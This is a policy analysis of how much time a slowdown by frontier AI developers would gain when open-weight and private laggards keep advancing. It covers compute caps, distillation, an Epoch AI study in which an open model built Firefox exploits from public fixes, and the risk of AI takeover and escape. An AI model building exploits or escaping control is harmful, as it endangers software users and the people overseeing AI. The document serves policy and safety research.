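Let G be the gap in index points between the frontier and the best laggard, and D the distance from today's frontier to the capability that the leaders want to delay. The leaders normally advance by v points a year. During the slowdown they keep a fraction s of that rate, while the laggards advance by w points a year. If w is greater than sv, the laggards draw level after

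G / (w − sv) years.

Without a slowdown, the leaders would reach the dangerous level after D/v years. With one, they reach it after D/(sv) years and the laggards after (D + G)/w, and the earlier date is the one that matters. The time gained is therefore

min(D/(sv), (D + G)/w) − D/v.

If the leaders halt completely, only the laggards' date counts.

Suppose v is 14 ECI points a year, roughly the recent rate at the frontier, and G is 8, the average gap that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026. Let D be 20. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of the task length that METR measures (ptd, 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*), so 20 points would mean tasks about 16 times as long.

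| What the leaders do | Laggards' rate (points a year) | Laggards draw level | Someone reaches the level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 14 | Never | 17 months (leaders) | None |
| Halve their pace | 14 | 14 months | 24 months (laggards) | 7 months |
| Halt | 14 | 7 months | 24 months (laggards) | 7 months |
| Halve their pace | 7 | Never | 34 months (leaders) | 17 months |
| Halt | 7 | 14 months | 48 months (laggards) | 31 months |

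If the laggards are independent, meaning that they keep up their pace without the leaders, a slowdown can gain at most the length of the lag, which is G/v, or about seven months, however distant the dangerous level is. The leaders would gain the full seven months by slowing to 71 per cent of their normal pace. Slowing further, whether to half pace or to a halt, would gain no more time and would let the laggards overtake them sooner.

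If the laggards are dependent and slow down too, the gain can be several times as long as the lag. The gain also grows with the distance, D. ptd cites an estimate that an AI that outperforms top experts would score 210 on the ECI, 41 points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If D is 41, a halt would gain 49 months instead of 31.

### How dependent would the laggards have to be?

A rate of 7 points a year is a guess, but it fits one published judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers distil American models and use American algorithms. Covering four to eight months of progress in a year means moving at a third to two thirds of the normal pace. The estimate is for China as a whole, but most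 of the Chinese developers near the frontier are private companies.

The economist Li Gan puts the same idea into equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). A follower advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by picking up the leader's methods. It starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and fitted the equations to them, so the model doesn't confirm the group's estimate. The equations imply that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader, which seems high for a company like Moonshot that develops many of its own methods.

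Gan also considers a follower with as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because compute keeps growing and the follower has more of it than the leader had at the same stage. A slowdown may therefore gain less time than the lag when the follower is fully independent.

The table's estimate of 31 months is probably too high. A dependent laggard doesn't slow down as soon as the leaders halt, because it still has 8 points' worth of existing work to copy. If it kept its normal pace until it caught up and then slowed to 7 points a year, the halt would gain 24 months. If the copying tapered off as the gap closed, the halt would gain about 27 months.

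Both figures also depend on the leaders staying halted after the laggards overtake them, which is hard to imagine. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, so it thinks domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so". If the leaders resumed as soon as the laggards caught up, the gain would equal the catch-up time, which is 14 months at a steady 7 points a year and about 10 months if the copying tapers off. Halving the pace would then gain more time than halting, because the leaders would never have to end the slowdown to protect their position.

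### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI reported the 8-point gap as a four-month lag, but the leaders take almost seven months to gain 8 points at their rate of 14 points a year. Epoch's generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up accounts for about two months of the difference.

Jumps in the frontier probably explain much of the rest. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. That 7.8-point gap equals 6.6 months of progress at the usual rate. But the lag is only about five months if it is counted from November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi's score with 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro jumped past that score by almost 2 points, which widened the gap in points without lengthening the lag in time.

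At a steady 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points. If the leaders halted and independent laggards kept their pace, the laggards would catch up in four months, so the slowdown would gain four months. If the laggards slowed to 7 points a year, a halt would gain 25 months and halving the pace would gain 17. The choice between the two figures therefore matters a lot if the laggards are independent and much less if they are not.

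### What the simple model leaves out

The leaders can choose how much compute to spend, but cutting it slows progress less than proportionally. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by only about four months. In that model, total compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Limiting the growth of compute may work better. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the task lengths that AI models can handle.

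The rates may also rise as AI does more of the research. If everyone's pace doubled to 28 points a year, the 8-point gap would be worth only about three and a half months. But if the leaders kept their best research models to themselves and only their pace doubled, a halt would gain about 15 months. Without the halt, the leaders would cover the 20 points in under nine months, while laggards, starting 8 points behind and still moving at 14 points a year, would need 24 months to reach the same level. The time gained therefore depends on whether laggards get research models as good as the leaders'.

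A single index also doesn't show how the lag differs between capabilities. If laggards progress independently of the leaders, a slowdown gains as much time as their lag in the capability the leaders want to delay. Published lags range from about six weeks to ten months depending on the test, so a slowdown aimed at automated AI research could gain much more or less time than one aimed at hacking.

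New entrants could shorten the gain further. Meta's closed model Muse Spark was only about two months behind the leaders in April 2026. If a company in that position stayed out of the slowdown and needed no help from the leaders, the slowdown would gain at most about two months. If researchers, investors and chips moved to the laggards, they could even reach the dangerous level sooner than the leaders would have without a slowdown. With the numbers in the table, this would happen if the laggards' rate of progress rose above 19.6 points a year, 40 per cent faster than normal. Such an increase would be hard for developers who could no longer learn from new frontier models.

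### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, is the best-specified proposal with an estimated delay. It proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and limit the share that goes to capability research. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

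They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Gan's equations give a somewhat smaller effect, with a cut in the research share from 50 to 15 per cent lengthening the 18-month period by a little over seven months. However, the two estimates start from different points and measure different milestones.

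The cap is meant for frontier companies, and the full version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has an appendix on how to define its scope if it applies only to them. A start-up or open-weight publisher outside that scope could keep devoting most of its compute to capability research. Dean and Larsen also list the use of outside compute among the evasions that worry them most. For example, a capped company might pay an uncapped one to generate training data. Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

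Selling more access could also help the laggards. A company that more than doubles the compute it uses to serve customers will probably have to cut prices to use it all, and some of those customers will want to distill its models by training their own on the answers. The cap would slow the leaders' research, but it would also make their existing models cheaper to distill.

In the illustrative model, leaders that keep 59 per cent of their normal pace would take a year longer to reach a target 20 points away. Independent laggards would cut that delay to seven months. The full year's delay would remain if the laggards' rate fell by at least 18 per cent, to about 11.5 points a year or less. Given how much laggards borrow, a fall of that size seems plausible even for the strongest of them.

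Private laggards matter much less to the smaller measures that companies and lawmakers were considering in late 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model for AI research. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept the wait in place throughout. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays automation by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A laggard four months behind could not undo a two-month delay, since the leaders would still automate AI research first.

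### What is a gain of a few months worth?

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on gaining a year or two to work on alignment. With the numbers above, a halt gains one year if the laggards slow by 18 per cent and two years if they slow by 42 per cent. If they don't slow down, it gains at most seven months, and perhaps only four.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. No plausible lead over trailing private developers is that long, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

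Gaining less time could still lower the risk considerably. In an example from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and limits on risk that still keep the United States ahead of China reduce it to about 40 per cent. Gan fits a rate of safety progress to those figures, treating the reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. Each month of ordinary safety research then multiplies the remaining danger by about 0.92. At that rate, a seven-month pause before the dangerous period would lower the risk from 75 per cent to about 54, and a four-month pause would lower it to about 63, not counting the danger from the laggards' own models. These results all depend on the judgement that Gan started from, so they show how the value of delay might shrink with its length, not how large the risk is.

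How the leaders use the time matters as much as how long they have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory in which the monthly danger halves every 2.9 months if all the compute goes to safety research. At that rate, seven months would reduce the danger to about a fifth of its initial level.

The leaders can also do more safety research without giving the laggards time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. In the calibrated example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. That is slightly better than the seven-month pause, but customers get less service. An advocate of slowing down could reply that the leaders should do both.

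### Should the leaders spend their lead early or late?

A slowdown can use up most of the leaders' lead even if they never fall behind. Suppose the leaders halve their pace while the laggards, who advance 7 points a year on their own, keep copying whatever is left to copy. The leaders still reach the dangerous level first and gain 17 months, but by then their lead has shrunk from 8 points to less than 1. If a test then revealed a serious problem, they would have about a month before the laggards reached the same level.

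This is a reason to save the lead for later. The AI Futures Project expects the danger to be greatest late in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would also be better at helping with safety and governance. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) likewise objects that pauses do not maximise the time available in the critical range of capabilities, and proposes adjustable limits on research compute instead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, while pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as their confidence in security changes.

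Saving the lead has its own risks. Gan finds that if a follower is racing, rules that slow the leader late in the period can raise the total risk even though they make the leader safer. The follower then catches up when both have very capable models. Rules that set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly and avoid this result. A lead can also shrink during a mutual pause. In Gan's example, two years of growth in compute cut the time the follower would need to catch up from 12 months to less than six.

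Theft could also wipe out a lead before anyone has used it. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign governments, so racing ahead might only give an attacker a better model to steal. Slowing down early while improving security could leave the leaders with a larger lead later. This argument applies less directly to start-ups and volunteer networks because they are unlikely to break into Anthropic, but they could benefit if a thief published the weights.

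Some people think the leaders could rebuild a lead after giving it up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American laboratory gained 14 points a year and the Chinese one about 7.4, rebuilding an 8-point lead would take a little over 14 months. Most start-ups have even less compute than the large Chinese developers. But the developers behind would start copying again as soon as the leaders pulled ahead, which may be why the compute advantage has not already produced a growing lead.

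Leaders might recover faster if they had kept improving their methods during the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on pretraining alone would let companies accumulate better algorithms that they were not yet using. When the limit ended, a company could quickly return close to its old trend. Rivals could also obtain the unused algorithms through leaks or theft and advance while the leaders waited. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* casts more doubt on a full recovery, partly because impressive new systems attract researchers to the field, and a pause delays that. If the old trend did return quickly, the leaders would regain their lead, but society would have to absorb the postponed progress in a short time.

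The AI Futures Project warns that waiting for the ideal moment to slow down is also risky, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a dangerous level, it may already have passed the next one, or the government may have changed its mind. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but they all support trying a moderate slowdown immediately, so that companies and regulators learn how to do it while mistakes would use up little of the lead.

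## What can be done with weights that are already public?

A slowdown limits new training, so models that developers have already published would stay in use. People could still run and improve them even if every leading developer stopped training tomorrow.

### Why nobody can take a model back

A person who downloads a model has a complete copy that works without any contact with the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button", because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

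Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody had kept a copy. Even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of, because training leaves many copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to outsiders that every copy is gone.

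Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The main requirement for running it is enough memory. Nvidia's B200 holds about 180 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and renting that server costs about $50 an hour. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter and would probably need two such servers. Running thousands of copies at once would take many more. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely people can use a published model more than whether they can use it at all.

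Capabilities similar to those of frontier models soon become available on much cheaper hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Benchmarks may overstate how well small models handle unfamiliar work, but rules for large data centres would not affect somebody running a small model at home.

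### How a published model gets better

Developers can make a published model more capable without a new frontier training run. They can train it further on a narrow subject, give it better software to work with, or let it use more computation on each question.

DeepSeek's work on V3 shows how large the gains can be. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base version of V3 solved 15.6 per cent of the problems. DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent without changing the model. The chip time for turning V3 into R1, the finished model, cost about 5 per cent as much as V3's final training run.

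Hacking skills have improved in a similar way. On CyberGym, which tests how well models can find known security flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7 per cent with the same test software, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained it specifically for this by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. The company probably changed other things between versions too, so the practice may not explain the whole rise. Building a working attack is harder than finding a known flaw. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 solved only 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests that skill, when it had two hours to work.

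Better software can supply a model with relevant information, run programs for it and keep track of its plans. In one test that noze cites, giving an unchanged older model more information about each task raised its score from 3.45 to 17.12 per cent. AISI found open-weight models weakest on long network attacks. If they fail there because they lose track of their plans, better software may help with that too.

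More computation helps most when a program can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The true figure is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Barnett warns that running a model for longer could eventually make it dangerously capable, though this might take so much computation that only large clusters could do it.

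People who have the weights can also remove a model's built-in safeguards.

Published models would therefore keep improving for some time after the leaders stopped. Nobody has measured how much these methods can improve a model before it needs a better base model, but Moonshot used them to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro in three months.

### Epoch AI's Firefox study

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could turn public security fixes into attacks. Mozilla publishes fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before delivering them to users. An attacker who recognises a fix during that interval can work out which flaw users still have.

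In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions, using only information that was public when Mozilla released that version. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had a few simple tools and worked without help after its first instruction.

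GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox, which Mozilla had released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. Epoch AI reported an unpublished flaw that the model had used in the most recent attacks, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

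In June, Anthropic reported that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Four months later, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download, was doing the same kind of work. The success rates are not comparable, because GLM-5.3 could choose which fixes to work on. A halt by the leading AI developers in September would not have changed GLM-5.3's result, because Z.ai had published the model's weights in August.

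### Which dangers depend on being ahead?

Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives the examples of a model that could help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A developer doesn't have to catch up with the leaders to cause this kind of harm. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Because soil contains a little uranium, governments eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. AI is more like the bombs in that world than like real nuclear weapons, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling.

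Other dangers depend on having a more capable model than everyone else. A government that wants lasting military superiority gains much less from a model that is a year behind its rivals'. The danger of losing control of an AI depends on both absolute and relative capability. The AI must be capable enough to escape and spread, but its chance of taking over also depends on how good the systems defending against it are.

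A slowdown by the leaders cannot remove a fixed-level danger that public models already pose. It can postpone the next such danger, but only until a laggard reaches the necessary level. It affects relative dangers sooner, because the leaders' advantage shrinks once the laggards advance faster than they do. A smaller advantage reduces the danger if the leaders might abuse their position, but increases it if somebody worse is close behind. Start-ups and volunteer networks matter mainly for the fixed-level dangers.

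### Would a slowdown weaken defenders?

Security is also partly a contest between attackers' models and defenders' models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders can win if they have wide access to the best models. There are far more defenders than attackers, they have more chips, and they can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the developers of those models monitor users and block abuse. So if the best closed models stay ahead of the open-weight ones, defenders will have the better tools.

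Mozilla's experience supports Saxe. With early access to Mythos Preview, the company found 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single Firefox release in April. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison 2026). The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that an attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expensive human work looking for it. If a machine can find such flaws cheaply, the defender can find them first.

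In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the older precedent of automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

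Saxe, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting access to models, not against slowing training, but their argument also applies to a slowdown. If trailing developers kept advancing while the leaders waited, attackers with open-weight models would narrow the gap with defenders using closed ones.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the next frontier capability will probably become public too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3's weights were public less than five months later. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders had used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders had that time because Anthropic restricted the model, which a company can also do while training new models more slowly. And if Z.ai depended partly on the leading developers, delaying Mythos Preview would also have delayed GLM-5.3.

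Many defenders are also short of time rather than good models. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). In one case, an attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw was disclosed. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, but that is only about a third of the median patching time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent rule that organisations must register to use their most capable models for security work.

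Firefox's experience supports both sides of the dispute. Mozilla used a frontier model to fix hundreds of flaws in the spring, but in the autumn a weaker, public model could still produce attacks on the browser from its newest fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release and then delivering them faster, which doesn't require a better model. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week.

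The wider evidence on attacks is still hard to interpret. In July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Saxe noted that AI had mostly improved existing kinds of attack and had not caused the crisis that supporters of restrictions implied should already have arrived. Early in the autumn, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump in risk. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October".

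In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Black October doesn't settle the question, because disclosures rise whether defenders or attackers are finding more flaws. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open-weight models help more overall.

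How much a slowdown would hurt defenders probably depends on who they are. Mozilla has skilled staff and can use a better model at once. A hospital that takes weeks to install an existing fix would gain more from a delay before the next attack tool becomes public.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone. In that time, society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some of this preparation uses AI, such as building new defensive software with the best models, but much of it does not, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends measures like these to complement limits on AI capabilities.

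Toner favours limited efforts to delay a capability's spread but opposes trying to prevent it permanently, which she thinks would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. Better forecasting also gives people more time to prepare, because they can start once they clearly see a capability coming. In her view, it was already clear by 2025 that models able to help novices make known pathogens were coming.

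A slowdown by the leaders can lengthen the time to prepare for a dangerous capability while shortening the period in which only they have it. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the capability is 20 ECI points above today's frontier and the best open-weight model is 8 points below that frontier. Suppose also that laggards publish their weights as soon as they reach the capability.

| What happens | Leaders reach it | It becomes public | Only the leaders have it for |
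|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 17 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| Leaders halve their pace, laggards keep theirs | 34 months | 24 months | No time |
| Leaders halve their pace, laggards slow as they run out of things to copy | 34 months | 35 months | 1 month |

If the laggards don't depend on the leaders, defenders lose their head start and get no extra time. If the laggards do, the capability becomes public 11 months later than it otherwise would, but defenders have the new model to themselves for one month instead of seven.

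That trade looks good for biological threats, since governments can stockpile equipment and screen DNA orders before the dangerous model exists. It looks worse for software flaws that only the new model can find, because defenders can't start looking for them until they have the model. The leading developers could avoid some of this loss by giving defenders access to the model before releasing or describing it.

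The buffer may also fail to protect anyone. Toner warns that AI could advance too fast or several threats could arrive together. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer early. Toner thinks adaptation works less well against losing control of AI, because humanity has no experience of machines more capable than itself. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has so far done little to strengthen society's defences, partly because this requires many agencies and organisations to work together. Extra months would not help much if governments used them the same way.

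### What people gain from open weights

Lambert and Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) argues that open models help students learn, let small companies build products cheaply and give businesses an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone else. Lambert and Xu also think, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that openness makes models safer. Saxe argues that American developers should publish more because otherwise much of the democratic world may run its computer systems on models under indirect Chinese control.

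The evidence that open weights benefit the economy is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Neither estimate measures open-weight models. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a programmer can read and correct a line of source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The evidence that people use open models is more direct. The programming site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

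A slowdown by the leaders would leave these benefits largely intact, because the published models would keep working. Rules against publishing new weights could reduce future benefits, but wouldn't take away the models people already have.

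## Are private laggards easier to restrain than rival states?

Any single private developer is easier to restrain than a rival state, at least for the government of the country it works in. That government can inspect the developer, fine it, cut off its supply of chips or put its directors on trial, none of which it can do to another government. But a slowdown may require restraining many private developers at once, and some of the most capable are in China, out of reach of American law.

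### What a government can withhold

A developer near the frontier needs chips, electricity, a data centre or a contract with a cloud company, investors, and a country whose courts protect its property. Governments can interfere with all of these. They can forbid Nvidia to fill an order, or they can make a cloud company close an account. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires 44 megawatts, and nobody can draw that much from the grid without the utility noticing. Few investors would put money into a company that was not allowed to train its next model.

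A rival state can provide most of these things for itself. It can pay for chips out of taxes, build a power station and put the data centre on a military base, and no foreign court can order it to stop.

But states have far more to bargain with than start-ups do. A rival government may accept limits on itself in order to limit its competitors, and an agreement it signs can bind every developer in its territory. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. In the agreement he has in mind, each country promises to restrain its own developers, including private ones, and lets the others check.

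Private developers can also move abroad. The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A large data centre is harder to move, but a company that has moved can rent chips wherever the law allows it.

### How fast a government can stop a company

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can act at home. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions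 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treats the result as licensing in practice.

The government needed only three days and used existing powers. However, Anthropic was easy to restrain because it obeyed and could switch off access to its models, which run on computers it owns or rents. If it had published the weights on 9 June, no order on 12 June could have recalled them. The Commerce Department also stopped the use of two finished models, which is much easier to check than whether a company has stopped training the next one.

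The decision hurt the United States abroad. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports experts' complaints that Washington was improvising decisions about access while trying to sell American AI to its allies. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". A government that suddenly restrains its own leading company may therefore send customers to laggards it can't restrain.

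### Many developers, each unlikely to go ahead

If N actors each have a probability p of going ahead with something dangerous, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of undoing the slowdown, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two rival states and 64 per cent with 20 private actors. To make the 20 private actors as safe as the two states, governments would have to reduce each private actor's chance to about half a per cent.

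Even well-meaning actors have this problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they think it would be good for the world. They all make errors of judgement, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. If one of them thinks publishing would do more good than harm, it will be published even if all the others are against it.

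The curse gets worse as the group grows. Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly conclude that publishing was beneficial 16 per cent of the time. At least one developer would do so 58 per cent of the time in a group of five, and 97 per cent of the time in a group of 20. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. This advice suits idealistic publishers of open weights better than companies that keep developing models for profit.

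Both calculations assume that the actors decide independently, which is unrealistic because private developers read the same research, share suppliers and investors, and are often subject to the same laws. Suppose there is an even chance that a new law stops all 20 actors, and that without the law each has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead. Each actor's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 64 to 44 per cent. If all 20 always made the same choice, that chance would be 5 per cent.

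The formula also includes actors who are willing but unable to train the dangerous model. If only four of the 20 could train it, the probability would be 19 per cent. But 5 per cent is far too low an estimate for a company whose business is training large models. Moonshot, for example, will almost certainly carry on unless somebody stops it.

At late-2026 costs, ability seems to be the tighter limit. About a dozen companies outside the three leaders have recently trained large models of their own and have the money to try again, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX. A government can monitor a dozen companies, but more developers will be able to match a given capability as the cost of doing so falls.

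### Which instruments reach which developers?

The table shows which developers the US government could reach by using each instrument without help from other governments.

| Instrument | Large companies with their own data centres | Start-ups that rent chips | People who further train a published model | Pools of home computers | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Only for their largest runs | Rarely | No | No |
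| Cloud reporting | Only for chips they rent | Yes | Only for large jobs | No | If they rent from American companies |
| Chip tracking | Yes | Through the owners of the chips | Rarely | No | Only for American chips |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | If the government can identify them | If there is an organiser to hold responsible | Only for products sold in the United States |
| Limits on publishing weights | Yes | Yes | If the government can identify them | If there is an organiser to hold responsible | No |

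### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger stated as an amount of training compute. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments like compute as a measure because training needs equipment that uses a lot of power, they can restrict access to advanced chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

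Anthropic proposed the same figure for the United States in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to test them, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and secure the weights. The government could block or deter a dangerous deployment, with fines tied to the company's worldwide revenue. But the rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

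A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP alone would cover Grok 4 and, narrowly, Thinking Machines' Inkling. It would not cover DeepSeek's V3, Kimi K2, Olmo 3 or any completed decentralised run. Adding the financial test would exempt more developers. Moonshot's yearly revenue was a little over $200 million in the spring, so even an American company of its size would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. The test protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but it also exempts some of the private laggards that could undo a slowdown.

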